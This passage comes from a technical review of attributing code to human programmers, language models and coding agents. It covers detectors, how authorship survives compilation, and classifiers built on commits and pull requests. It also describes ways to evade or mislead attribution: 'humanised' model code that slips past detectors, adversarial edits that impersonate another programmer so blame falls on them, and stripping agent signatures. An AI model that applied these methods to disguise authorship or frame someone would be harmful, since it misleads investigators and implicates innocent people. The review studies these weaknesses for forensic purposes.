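A change of model harmed most detectors more than paraphrasing did. The main exceptions were two methods based on token probabilities, which are sensitive to small changes in wording. Paraphrasing hardly affected the detection of code by four models that don't reason step by step before they answer, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Detection fell more for reasoning models such as o3-mini. The effect on the first four may have been small because each model paraphrased its own code and could replace one of its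 habits with another. *Code Fingerprints* mentions an earlier observation that language models vary the style only a little when they rewrite machine-written code.

*Droid* covers code that people and models wrote together. Orel, Paul and colleagues had models continue a human-written file, fill a gap in it or rewrite it. Their best detector, DroidDetect, sorted code into human-written, machine-written and machine-refined with an overall F1 of about 95%. The best classifier on AICD Bench recognised only 39.1% of such mixed code.

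The contrast probably depends largely on how closely the test data resembled the training data. A version of DroidDetect trained only on general-purpose code scored 93.05% on more code of that kind, but 46.22% on solutions to algorithmic problems. Similarly, a version trained only on C and C++ scored 92.62% on those languages, but 56.43% on Python.

The researchers also collected "humanised" code, written by models they prompted or further trained to write more like people. The table shows how often several detectors recognised human-written code as human and humanised code as machine-written.

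| Detector | Human-written code recognised | Humanised code caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 53% | 10% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 84% | 48% |
| CoDet-M4 classifier | 38% | 63% |
| CoDet-M4 classifier, retrained on Droid | 96% | 51% |
| DroidDetect, larger version | 98% | 92% |

GPTZero, a commercial detector, missed nine out of ten humanised programs. The original CoDet-M4 classifier caught more of them, but only because it labelled most code as machine-written, including code written by people. After retraining, it raised almost no false alarms and caught about half of the humanised code.

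DroidDetect did much better because its training data included humanised samples. Those samples came from the same procedures as the ones in the test, so the result shows that a detector can learn to recognise humanising methods it was trained on, but not whether DroidDetect would recognise new ones. The researchers also didn't test whether humanised code can still be traced to the model that wrote it.

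### Imitation and false attribution

An altered program can also lead a classifier to name someone who did not write it. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) examined this risk with contest code by 204 programmers. Targeted edits defeated two earlier classifiers of human style, one of them by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, in about 99% of attempts, lowering their accuracy from over 88% to 1%.

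The researchers then altered each person's code to look like another's. For each programmer, the altered code of 77% to 81% of possible impersonators, on average, fooled the classifiers. Fifteen people in a separate study found the altered code plausible and hard to tell from unaltered code, so a careful reader may not notice the imitation either. Quiring and colleagues point out that a malware developer could use this technique to blame someone else.

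The main results assume a capable attacker, who can submit code to the classifier and see its scores. They also concern human programmers and older classifiers. But both classifiers used more than names and layout. The researchers conclude that syntax and control flow are not reliable evidence of authorship, because compilers regularly rewrite both. If they are right, a classifier that relies on deep structure could still be vulnerable to deliberate imitation.

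Language models could make imitation easier, since a user can ask for a different style. Tihanyi and colleagues list deliberate "style spoofing" as a possible weakness of attributing code to models, but didn't test it. A model may also imitate another unintentionally, by following the conventions in a file it edits. Distillation can make everything a model writes resemble another model's work, as with the Kimi texts that most resembled Claude's.

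Even occasional imitation makes a match much less informative. Take the earlier example of a likelihood test with a 96% recognition rate and a 2% rate of false matches, where a match raised a suspect's probability from 20% to about 92%. Now suppose that a tenth of the other files imitate the suspected model, and that 80% of the imitations fool the test. The rate of false matches becomes:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 80% = 9.8%

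A match now raises the probability only to about 71%. If half of the other files were imitations, a match would raise the probability to about 37%. The published error rates for naming models come from code that nobody had tried to pass off as another model's, so an investigator would have to estimate the share of imitations from the circumstances of the case, such as who had a motive to shift the blame.

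## What survives compilation

Investigators often have only a compiled program, because malware authors and most software companies don't release their source code. Compilation removes the comments, the layout and most of the names, and may rearrange the program's structure. Researchers have tested since 2011 whether a human programmer's style survives compilation, but they have barely begun to test this for language models.

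### One program through the compiler

The C program below adapts an example that Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*, take from earlier work:

```c
void report(int sum, int i) {
    for (; i > 0; i--) {
        if (i % 2 == 0)
            sum += 2 * i;
        else
            sum -= 1;
    }
    printf("%d\n", sum);
}

int main(int argc, char **argv) {
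    report(atoi(argv[1]), 3);
    return 0;
}
```

The program reads a number, adjusts it three times and prints the result. Without optimisation, a compiler translates it almost line by line, so the machine code still has two functions, a loop and a test for even numbers. An optimising compiler can change it in three steps:

1. Inlining replaces the call to report with a copy of that function's body.
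2. Loop unrolling writes out the body of the loop three times, because the compiler can see that i will be 3, then 2, then 1.
3. Constant folding works out i % 2 and 2 * i in each copy. The compiler then deletes the branches that can never run.

This is what remains of the program's work:

```c
int sum = atoi(argv[1]);
sum -= 1;
sum += 4;
sum -= 1;
printf("%d\n", sum);
```

The loop has become three additions, two of which add −1, and a compiler can merge them into a single addition of 2. Source code that simply added 2 to the input could compile to the same instructions. Syntax-tree features record choices like the helper function, the countdown loop and the if statement in source code, but none of these can be seen in the compiled code here. The calls to atoi and printf survive, as does the format string.

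Most loops don't vanish like this, because they depend on data that the compiler doesn't have. The table shows what usually happens to each kind of evidence in a Linux program written in C.

| Evidence | Not optimised, symbols kept | Optimised and stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and layout | Gone | Gone |
| Local variable names | Gone, unless there is debugging information | Gone |
| Names of the program's own functions | Kept | Gone |
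| Strings, such as error messages | Kept | Mostly kept |
| Names of shared library functions | Kept | Kept |
| Division into functions | Kept | Partly lost through inlining |
| Loops and branches | Kept as jumps | Often rearranged |
| Algorithm | Kept | Mostly kept |
| Data layout | Kept as sizes and distances | Mostly kept |

An optimising compiler may speed up a bubble sort but won't normally turn it into a quicksort. Library names survive stripping because the system needs them to connect the program to its shared libraries at startup. If the programmer copies the library functions into the program (static linking), stripping removes those names too.

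A compiled program also contains code that its author didn't write. Compilers add start-up code, generate default constructors for C++ classes and insert pieces of template libraries. A classifier may learn this code as part of the author's style.

### The first attempts

*Who Wrote This Code?* (Rosenblum, Zhu and Miller, 2011) compares two contestants' solutions to the same problem. One contestant wrote many small functions and used several classes from the C++ standard library, while the other wrote almost everything as one long C function. The control-flow graphs of the two compiled programs look very different.

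Rosenblum and colleagues didn't try to guess which habits would survive. They defined simple patterns and counted every instance in 1,747 C and C++ programs:

| Feature | What it records | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Byte n-grams | Runs of three or four bytes | 391,056 |
| Idioms | One to three instructions in a row, without specific addresses and constants | 54,705 |
| Graphlets | Three connected blocks of the control-flow graph | 37,358 |
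| Supergraphlets | The same, after merging neighbouring blocks | 117,997 |
| Call graphlets | Which function calls can follow which | 8,062 |
| Library calls | How often the program calls each library function | 152 |

They ranked the features by how much each revealed about the author and gave the best ones to a linear support vector machine. For each author, this classifier learns a weighted sum of the features that separates the author's programs from everyone else's. It identified the correct author out of ten 81% of the time. Ali and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't state the compiler, the optimisation level or whether the programs were stripped, so it is hard to know how much evidence the classifier had.

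Rosenblum and colleagues also tried to group programs by author without labelled examples of those authors' work. Such a method can group programs by what they do instead of by who wrote them. To reduce this risk, they used labelled programs by other authors to learn a distance measure that placed programs by the same person close together, then applied it to the unlabelled programs.

### A pipeline with 96% accuracy

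The best-known result comes from Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018), in *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*. Caliskan had also led the 2015 study of contest source code, and the newer method applies many of the same ideas to compiled programs:

1. A simple disassembler called ndisasm turns the file into instructions. It doesn't understand the file format, so it starts at the first byte and decodes everything, including data.
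2. A second disassembler, radare2, does understand the format. It extracts instructions, function names, strings and control-flow graphs.
3. The researchers replace the hexadecimal numbers in the instructions with one generic word, so that a particular address can't identify a file. They then count single words and short runs of words.
4. The decompiler Hex-Rays produces approximate C code, on average about 900 lines for 70 lines of original source. The parser Joern builds syntax trees from this code, and the researchers count words, node types and parent-child pairs.
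5. Feature selection discards nearly everything. Information gain reduces 705,000 features to fewer than 2,000, and a second step keeps 53 that predict the author well without duplicating one another.
6. A random forest of 500 decision trees names the author.

The programs came from 100 Google Code Jam contestants who had each solved nine problems. The researchers compiled them without optimisation, kept the symbols and always tested on a problem that was not in the training data. Accuracy was just over 30% with all 705,000 features, rose to 90% after the first round of feature selection and reached 96% after the second. The 53 selected features worked equally well on another 100 contestants, so the selection hadn't merely fitted the first group.

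Caliskan and colleagues compare their accuracy with that of the 2011 method:

| Programmers | 2011 method | New features, support vector machine | New features, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 61% | 84% | 96% |
| 191 | 51% | 81% | 92% |
| 600 | | 71% | 83% |

With 100 programmers, the new features account for 23 of the 35 points gained and the random forest for the other 12. The two studies used different samples of programs, so this division is approximate.

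The researchers also tested harder conditions. All but the last row of this table are for 100 contestants.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Optimisation level 1 | 93% |
| Optimisation levels 2 and 3 | 89% |
| Obfuscated with Obfuscator-LLVM | 88% |
| Stripped, not optimised | About 72% |
| 50 GitHub authors | 65% |

Obfuscator-LLVM lowered the classifier's accuracy by only eight points, even though it substitutes instructions, adds fake branches and flattens control flow. Stripping the binaries lowered it by 24 points without changing any instructions. This pattern is strange for a classifier that is supposed to recognise how people structure code.

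All these results assume that the investigator knows the compiler and its settings and can compile the training programs the same way. Otherwise the classifier might separate programs by compiler instead of by author. Caliskan and colleagues cite earlier work that identified the compiler family and optimisation level with 99% accuracy, so the assumption is reasonable for ordinary compilers.

In an open-set test, the classifier was given 900 programs by 100 people who weren't in its training data. It attributed every program to somebody, but with lower confidence than it usually had in its correct answers. Rejecting answers below a confidence of about 0.72 gave 90% accuracy over 1,800 programs, half of them by unknown authors. In a trial with 13 programs from a hacker forum, the classifier correctly identified three members and rejected the only program by a fourth.

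### Where the evidence came from

The decompiler was the main novelty, but only ten of the 53 selected features came from decompiled code, and only four of those described syntax trees. Eight others came from radare2 and the remaining 35 from ndisasm, which decodes data as if it were code. Caliskan and colleagues knew about this flaw but kept ndisasm because they thought a statistical classifier might tolerate the errors.

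The researchers offer separate evidence that source-level style survives. A syntax tree built from decompiled code didn't look much like the original, and the average similarity between source and decompiled features was 0.35, where 1 means identical. But when the researchers trained a model to predict the source features from the decompiled ones, the predictions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the originals.

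This second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because contest programs resemble one another and a model that always predicted an average program might also score well. The correlation between predicted and true values is more informative because it measures whether the model can predict how programs differ. It averaged 0.32 over 150 features and ranged from −0.12 to 0.69, so evidently only some habits leave recoverable traces in the compiled program.

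### The replication

Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment with the published code. They couldn't obtain the original dataset, which its owners had withheld for privacy reasons, so they built a similar one from contests between 2008 and 2020. (The original stopped at 2014.) It had 647 contestants who had solved the same nine problems and whose solutions all compiled. The researchers drew several random groups of each size and averaged the results:

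| Programmers | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 81.55% |
| 50 | | 73.20% |
| 100 | 96% | 62.89% |

Accuracy also depended heavily on who was in the group. Among the groups of 20, it ranged from 70.0% to 89.4%.

To find out what the classifier was using, Ali and colleagues chose ten contestants, five from a model that did well and five from one that did badly. For each, they examined the ten features that most influenced the classifier's answers. After removing repeats, they had 64 features. Ndisasm produced 33 of these, and 29 of those 33 came from parts of the file that contain no code.

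They show how this happens with a program that stores one large constant. The constant takes up eight bytes, and ndisasm decodes them as several instructions, including an interrupt and a conditional jump that the program never executes. The 29 misread features came from several sources, with some features counted twice:

| Source of the misread bytes | Features |
|---|---|
| Name of the source file | 6 |
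| Names of functions such as freopen | 4 |
| Strings that a contestant used repeatedly | 2 |
| Other symbol names | 13 |
| Bytes that aren't text, such as file offsets | 6 |

The most serious problem is that the filenames in this dataset contained the contestants' usernames. The compiler stores the source filename in the symbol table even when debugging information isn't requested, so the classifier could partly identify authors by recognising fragments of their usernames.

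The researchers then limited ndisasm to the section of the file that holds code and changed nothing else. These are the results for 20 contestants, where guessing would be right 5% of the time:

| Optimisation | Whole file | Code section only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.55% | 68.22% |
| Level 1 | 80.66% | 57.44% |
| Level 2 | 79.11% | 54.22% |
| Level 3 | 80.11% | 54.00% |
| For small size | 80.22% | 56.22% |

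Optimisation seems to barely lower the scores in the middle column, but it lowers those in the last column by 11 to 14 points. Ali and colleagues suggest that optimisation left the data sections largely unchanged, so it had little effect on a classifier that relied on them. This could also explain the small losses from optimisation and obfuscation in the original study.

Accuracy among 20 contestants was 57.74% for stripped programs compiled without optimisation, with ndisasm again decoding the whole file. None of these tests used programs that were both stripped and optimised, although released software often is.

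Some of the misread data is relevant to authorship, such as a contestant's habit of always writing results to a file called "0.out" or always calling freopen. Limiting ndisasm to the code removed these habits from its output along with the leaked usernames, so the drop from 82% to 68% probably overstates how much of the accuracy was spurious. But radare2 and the decompiler could still supply function names, so the 68% doesn't come from machine instructions alone.

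### Why the two studies disagree

Different feature selection explains little of the gap between 96% and 63%. The published code contained only the first of the original study's two selection steps, and Ali and colleagues kept 200 features because 53 worked badly. But the second step had added only six percentage points in the original study.

The choice of contestants may matter more. Meng, Miller and Jha (2018), in *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification*, did have the original source files and feature-extraction code. They compiled the files for 64-bit machines with a newer compiler and reached 90% accuracy with 30 authors. Ali and colleagues reached less than 82% with only 20, which suggests that the original contestants were easier to tell apart. The later contests don't seem to explain the lower accuracy, because when Ali and colleagues tested a small sample from the original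 years only, accuracy was notably lower still.

Nobody has shown that usernames leaked into the original experiment. If they did, the leak could have raised the 96%, but it can't explain the 72% for stripped programs, because stripping deletes the symbol table that holds the filename. The 72% was among 100 people, and it is well above the replication's 57.74% for stripped programs among 20 people. Strings could account for part of the 72%, since stripping leaves them in place and ndisasm decodes them too.

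Ali and colleagues have a similar suspicion about Abuhamad and colleagues' neural network, which reportedly achieved very high accuracies on optimised, stripped and obfuscated contest programs. Error messages and format strings usually survive all three treatments. Ali and colleagues couldn't check their suspicion because neither the code nor the data was available.

Human style survives compilation to some extent, since even 54% accuracy among 20 people is more than ten times the rate for guessing. But a method that is wrong nearly half the time when choosing among 20 known candidates is a poor basis for accusing anyone. Meng and colleagues also showed that someone can alter a compiled program so that such a classifier misidentifies its author, without changing what the program does.

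### Functions from real projects

All of these methods assign one author to a whole program, but software outside contests rarely has only one. Xiaozhu Meng, who led the study of altered binaries, had earlier attributed single basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that always execute from start to finish. Ali and colleagues report that this reached about 52% accuracy among 282 authors, using 831,000 blocks from 170 optimised programs. That is impressive for so little code, since chance would give about 0.4%, but the method still attributed nearly half the blocks to the wrong person.

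*OCEAN* tests whether the same person wrote two compiled functions, and neither author has to be in the training data. It uses the encoder UniXcoder to turn each function into a vector. Training moves vectors closer together if their functions have the same author and further apart if they don't. OCEAN then classifies two new functions as having the same author if the angle between their vectors is small enough.

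The training data came from 464 open-source C and C++ projects with 1,254 authors. The researchers compiled each project with debugging information to match every function to its source, and used the project's edit history to determine who had written it. They tested the network on seven other projects, including Bitcoin, curl, OpenSSH and PHP. Testing on separate projects prevents the network from succeeding by relying on quirks of its training data, a weakness the researchers found in several earlier studies.

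OCEAN had a ROC AUC of 0.86 on the test projects, even with high optimisation. Training on the 464 projects gave results 7% better than training on Google Code Jam, which is further evidence that contest code is a poor substitute for ordinary software.

It is hard to judge from the 0.86 figure how well OCEAN would work in practice. Functions in the test projects had 2.19 authors on average, so "the same author" isn't always well defined. Two functions by the same person also usually come from the same project and share its conventions and data structures. How much this helps OCEAN depends on how many of the test's different-author pairs also came from a single project.

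The researchers propose using OCEAN to check software updates by comparing each changed function with all the functions in the previous version. It would flag any changed function that seems to have a new author, in case an attacker inserted it. They warn that so many comparisons will produce some unusual scores by chance, which rules out one fixed threshold. New contributors also join projects for ordinary reasons, so reviewers could use the flags only to decide where to look first.

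Few researchers work on attributing binaries. *SoK*, a survey of machine learning for analysing binaries, covers 246 papers published since 2015. It lists 41 on detecting malware, 37 on sorting malware into families and only three on identifying programmers.

### Compiled code by language models

Choudhury, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test of compiled code by language models in *GoCoMA*. They took the C programs that Bisztray and colleagues had collected from eight models and compiled each one to an object file, which contains the machine code for one source file before a linker joins it with other code into a runnable program.

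The method treats the object file as a picture. Every three bytes become the red, green and blue values of one pixel, in rows of 256 pixels. An image-recognition network turns the picture into a vector, and a small classifier uses the vector to choose among the eight language models. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Input | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Object file only | 71.50% |
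| Source code only | 94.13% |
| Both | 98.92% |

For comparison, three general-purpose language models that saw the source code but no labelled examples chose the right author 52% to 66% of the time. An object file therefore keeps a good deal of evidence about which model wrote the program. It is less clear whether this evidence survives in the kind of file an investigator usually has.

An object file normally has a symbol table, and Choudhury and colleagues don't mention removing it. If it was left in, the picture would include the names the model chose for its functions, along with the strings. Like ndisasm, the method doesn't distinguish data from code. The compiler may also have stored each source file's name. The paper doesn't describe how the files were named, but if the names indicated the model, the classifier could have learned them.

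The test probably also shares a weakness with the earlier work on this dataset. The researchers balanced the models across training and test data but don't say they kept the tasks separate, so most test programs may closely resemble training programs by the same model.

The gain from combining source and object file is also puzzling. A compiler produces the object file from the source, so the object file can't contain new evidence about the author, apart from traces of how the researchers handled it. Adding it might help because the source encoder misses something, such as the end of a long program, or because filenames leak the author's identity.

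Some of the reported figures also conflict. If the test set has equal numbers of programs from all eight models, as the paper describes, 94.13% accuracy implies a macro-F1 of at least 93%, but the paper reports 86.09%. Attribution is probably more accurate for source code than for object files, but the exact numbers need confirmation.

Choudhury and colleagues ran a second test on CoDet-M4, which mixes human-written code with code by five models. Accuracy from compiled files was 71.00%, but always answering "human" would have scored about 51%. Much of the code is Java and Python, which compile to bytecode that keeps many names. When a program didn't compile, the researchers used a cleaned-up version of its text, so some files counted as compiled were source code.

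The researchers acknowledge that a different compiler, linker or optimisation setting could change the pictures, and that they didn't test obfuscation or other edits. No published study appears to have tested whether a classifier can identify which language model wrote the source code of a linked, stripped executable.

Results from source code don't show whether attribution survives compilation. Tihanyi and colleagues argue that their JavaScript classifiers rely on structure and data flow, which would make attribution after compilation more feasible. But an optimising compiler, unlike JavaScript mangling, doesn't preserve the whole syntax tree. A stripped binary also lacks comments and names, which help most in attributing source code.

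Labelled code is easy to generate, which helps attribution because an investigator can compile a suspected model's programs with the settings that seem to have been used for the suspicious file.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A convincing test would have to avoid the leaks described above and measure separately what each kind of evidence contributes. It could work as follows:

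1. Write 500 programming tasks that each leave many choices open, such as a small file server or a log analyser. Use 300 for training, 100 for tuning the classifier and 100 for the final test, so that no task appears in two groups.
2. Have eight current models solve every task in C, with varied prompts, some of which impose a house style. Save every program under the same filename.
3. Have four other models solve the 200 tasks outside the training set. Use two of these models to set the threshold for answering "none of the candidates", and save the other two for the final test.
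4. Compile every program with GCC and Clang at four optimisation levels, link it and strip it. Keep all eight versions of a program in the same group.
5. Train on programs from one compiler and test on the other, as well as on the same one.

This makes 4,800 programs and 38,400 executables. Generating the code would cost roughly $50 at the price Bisztray and colleagues paid, about a cent per program. Longer programs and newer models would cost more, but money is unlikely to be why nobody has run such a test.

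At least one of the unknown models should be a newer release from a family the classifier was trained on. Djire found that detectors for source code go out of date as new models appear, and a classifier for binaries may too.

The researchers would then repeat the test on a series of versions, each with less evidence than the one before:

| Version | Evidence newly removed |
|---|---|
| Source code | None |
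| Executable with symbols | Comments, layout and local names |
| Stripped executable | Names of the program's own functions |
| Stripped, without strings | Wording of messages and formats |
| Stripped, without strings or library names | Choice of library functions |

The safest way to remove strings is to replace them all with the same text before compiling, because blanking them in the compiled file would leave their lengths visible. The altered programs wouldn't work properly, but nobody needs to run them.

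Simple classifiers should go through the same tests. One could use only the strings, another only the library calls and a third only the file size. If the file size alone identifies the language model half the time, a neural network with 60% accuracy has learned little about style.

The researchers should also count how often two models' programs compile to identical code. No method can tell those programs apart, so their frequency limits any classifier's accuracy. The limit would probably be lower for short routine functions than for whole programs, so both are worth measuring.

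With 100 test tasks and eight known models, each version has 800 test programs. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, or somewhat more because programs for the same task resemble one another. Ali and colleagues found large differences between groups of authors, so the results should include accuracy for each model and for different sets of candidates as well as the overall average.

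If accuracy collapsed once the strings were gone, attribution would depend on evidence that anyone can change by rewording a few messages. If it stayed well above chance in the last version at high optimisation, the models' code would contain patterns in its algorithms, control flow or data layout that are harder to disguise. Results on unknown models matter just as much to an investigator. A classifier that was right 80% of the time about known models, but confidently attributed most programs from unknown models to one of the known ones, would be of little use on a file that could have come from any model.

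## Identifying coding agents from commits and pull requests

A code repository keeps much of the text around a program, most of which a compiler removes. Each commit has a message describing the change. Developers often propose a group of commits to a project as a pull request, which has a title and a description, and the project's maintainers can accept or reject it. Coding agents now write all of this, so an investigator can look for an agent's habits in its messages and working methods as well as in its code.

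### Why the product is easier to recognise than the model

When an agent fixes a bug, it decides how many commits to make, how much to write about each one and how many files to change. The product's instructions and templates influence these decisions.

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 recorded runs of agents on programming tasks and measured how much the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, affects their behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 made 92.4% of its edits with Claude Code's editing tool when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a generic harness, the same model used the built-in editing tool for 37.0% of its edits and made many of the others with shell commands.

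A user can also change the model without changing the product. According to the blog VelvetShark, Claude Code by default ends each commit message with a co-author line naming the model that made the commit, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. The product's instructions probably stay much the same whichever model the user picks, which should make the product easier to recognise. But the main datasets of commits and pull requests record only the product, so researchers can't use them to measure how well the same evidence would identify the model.

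### Signatures as labels

Researchers can't label commits in public repositories by generating the code themselves, so they rely on authorship signatures instead. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, describes several kinds:

| Signature | Example | Commits found |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | OpenHands | 7,972 |
| Text in the commit message | "Generated by Replit" | 385,668 |
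| A suffix on the developer's name | "(aider)" | 25,215 |

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) used a simple search for "claude", "cursor" or "copilot" in the author and co-author fields. On its own, this rule would also match a programmer named Claude. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) used similar pattern matching and found 148,519 commits with an AI co-author in 3,392 repositories.

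An agent may have written code that has no signature. *Agentic Much?* (2026), which used signatures to measure how many projects have adopted agents, points out that users can turn all of them off. In Claude Code, this takes one line in the settings. A signature can also appear when no agent was involved. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft!*, Microsoft's VS Code editor added a Copilot co-author line even to commits by people who had disabled Copilot, and Microsoft reversed the change after developers noticed.

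### Naming the agent behind a pull request

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) trained classifiers on 33,580 pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub. Of the five agents included, OpenAI Codex opened the most pull requests (64.9%), followed by GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, with only 458 (1.4%).

Ghaleb computed 53 features of each pull request and dropped 12 that largely duplicated others. The remaining 41 covered the length and layout of commit messages, the bullets and links in the description, the number and type of files changed, the density of comments in the code and the time of submission. XGBoost, the decision-tree method that Bisztray and colleagues also used, identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%.

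That figure weights each agent by its number of pull requests, so Codex accounts for nearly two thirds of it. The unweighted average of the five agents' F1 scores is about 89%. The classifier recognised 99% of Codex's pull requests but only 57% of Claude Code's, and it attributed 137 of Claude Code's 458 pull requests to Devin.

The most informative feature was the share of commit messages longer than one line. This feature was especially important for recognising Codex, so Ghaleb concluded that Codex writes unusually detailed messages, but a second study of the same pull requests found the opposite.

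*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) removed everything that named the agent, starting with signature lines, then links and templates from the agent's maker, and finally any remaining mention of the product. The share of multi-line messages fell from 0.55 to 0.02 for Copilot and from 0.84 to 0.28 for Devin, because signature lines had made one-line messages look longer. Codex's messages were the shortest, with a median of 35 characters. The first study's importance score had shown that the feature helped distinguish Codex, but not whether Codex scored high or low on it.

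AgenTag, the new method, turns a pull request's title, description and commit messages into vectors and adds the 41 features. It learns to group pull requests by author, much as OCEAN does with compiled functions, and attributes a new one to the agent whose average vector is most similar to its own. It reached a weighted F1 of 0.96 and a macro-F1 of 0.84 without signatures.

Ghaleb measured how much the signatures contributed by putting them back into a text-only version of the classifier. Weighted F1 rose from 0.947 to 0.973, so most of the evidence was elsewhere in the text. For Claude Code, however, F1 rose from 0.446 to 0.717. The lower figure is fairer because AIDev identified Claude Code's pull requests by their signature line, and a classifier that sees this line has partly been given the label.

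Ghaleb also compared different kinds of evidence, using a more balanced sample with at most 2,500 pull requests per agent:

| Evidence | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Added code | 0.589 |
| Commit messages | 0.771 |
| Title and description | 0.825 |
| The 41 features | 0.847 |
| All text | 0.890 |
| All text and the 41 features | 0.909 |
| All text, the 41 features and added code | 0.907 |

Adding the code to the other evidence didn't help. Ghaleb concludes that agents differ much more in how they describe changes than in the code they write. This may not contradict the high accuracies reported for naming models from source code, because the tests were very different. AgenTag's code encoder received at most the first 4,000 characters of added code, and Ghaleb didn't train it further for this task. Simple measures such as comment density did even worse, so truncation can't be the whole explanation.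 An agent that edits an existing file has to follow that file's conventions, whereas the models in the earlier tests wrote programs from scratch. Two agents that run the same model may also write very similar code.

AgenTag worked fairly well on repositories absent from its training data, although the text-only version's macro-F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.738. When Ghaleb trained it on earlier pull requests and tested it on later ones, macro-F1 was 0.749.

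### Detecting agents' commits without signatures

A label on a pull request doesn't show who wrote each commit in it, and many commits enter a project without a pull request. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied single commits. The task was to detect whether an agent wrote a commit, without identifying which agent.

One study collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 public repositories in three 15-month periods. The first period ended before language-model assistants appeared, the second came after they appeared, and the third ran from June 2025 to August 2026, when agents were in wide use. The study identified Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules by their accounts, and Claude Code by its co-author line. It found about 170,000 agent commits, 83% of them by Claude Code. It left out Codex because none of its rules could identify Codex's commits, so some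 commits counted as human may be Codex's.

Horikawa and colleagues then masked the signatures. They deleted lines that credited an agent, along with links and templates from its maker, and replaced any remaining product names with a placeholder. They always tested the detectors on repositories absent from the training data, and kept agents' commits at their natural share of 5.9%.

Message length was the clearest difference. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, while the median human message had 10. The table shows how well several detectors did on 2.7 million commits. The first used 32 numerical features of the message, the files and the code. The others used word frequencies, weighted toward rarer words.

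| Evidence | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 features | 0.792 | 18.4% | 47.3% |
| Words in the message and the code change | 0.859 | 33.2% | 49.7% |
| Words in the message only | 0.859 | 32.0% | 53.4% |
| Words in the code change only | 0.716 | 14.6% | 38.8% |

About two thirds of the commits that the most precise detector flagged were written by humans. It flagged about 6% of human commits, but there were 16 times as many of those as agent commits. The AUC of 0.859 doesn't reflect this problem, and neither does the detector's weighted F1 of 0.919, which mostly measures how well it recognises human commits.

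A detector can achieve much of this performance without machine learning on code. One that used only the numbers of changed lines, changed files and words in the message had an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as the detector with 32 features.

More powerful models relied on the same evidence. On a balanced sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol scored 0.802 with 16 labelled examples, about the same as the detector with 32 features. A detector built on the encoder CodeBERT scored 0.846 with the commit message and the code change, but only 0.589 with the code change alone.

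### Changes of similar size

Agents may work on different tasks than people do, and a large feature needs more code than a typo fix. Horikawa and colleagues therefore compared each agent's commits with human commits from the same repository, month and programming language. The commits in each pair were also in the same ranges for message length, lines changed and files changed.

For Claude Code, the AUC of the 32-feature detector fell from 0.786 to 0.543, little better than guessing. The AUC of the word-based detector fell from 0.860 to 0.600, or to 0.533 when it used only the code change. Copilot was easier to recognise, and the AUC of the 32-feature detector on its commits fell from 0.824 to 0.692.

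This test is harsh because Claude Code does tend to write long messages, and matching on length removes that evidence. But a user can change that habit with one instruction, and the size of a change may depend on the task rather than on habit. On this evidence, little would remain to identify Claude Code's commits if its users asked for short messages and gave it the same work as their colleagues.

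Signatures can also remain after an incomplete clean-up. In the tests on commits of similar size, the word-based detector scored 0.737 for Copilot, but 0.907 when the researchers left in general co-author lines and the "Initial plan" lines that Copilot's workflow produces. Neither kind of line has to name Copilot, but 85% of the sampled Copilot messages had a co-author line, compared with 6% of human ones.

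### New agents and later months

New agents appear often, so Horikawa and colleagues also removed one agent at a time from the training data. They excluded every repository where that agent had worked and then tested the detectors on its commits. The table gives the ROC AUC.

| Agent absent from training | Its commits in the test | 32 features | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 141,034 | 0.702 | 0.524 |
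| Copilot | 27,179 | 0.706 | 0.630 |
| Cursor | 1,160 | 0.898 | 0.739 |
| Google Jules | 313 | 0.921 | 0.835 |
| Devin | 75 | 0.893 | 0.889 |

The vocabulary of other agents was almost useless for recognising Claude Code. The high scores at the bottom of the table are based on few commits and may partly reflect the many wordy Claude Code messages in the training data. Thresholds transferred even worse than rankings. With a threshold chosen on the other agents, the detector with 32 features caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, about 700 out of 141,034.

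Ghaleb also tested whether AgenTag could recognise that a pull request came from an agent outside its training data. The average ROC AUC was 0.837. AgenTag could then learn to identify the new agent from ten labelled pull requests without retraining, but macro-F1 over all five agents was only 0.674.

The commits of known agents also change over time. Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and did not retrain it. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August. They suggest that Copilot's templates were responsible. The share of Copilot's commit messages with an "Initial plan" line fell from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April and later rose again. A change in how projects merged Copilot's work could therefore look like a change in Copilot itself.

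For Claude Code, the same detector's AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.78, but with its original threshold it caught at most 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any later month. Its precision rose from 2.8% to 32.0% without the detector improving, because Claude Code's share of all the commits had grown from 0.3% to 10.8%.

Retraining helped in some cases. On commits from August 2026, the word-based detector's AUC for Claude Code was 0.631 when trained on June 2025 alone and 0.801 when trained on everything up to July 2026. More training data did not clearly improve detection of Copilot.

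### A disputed pull request

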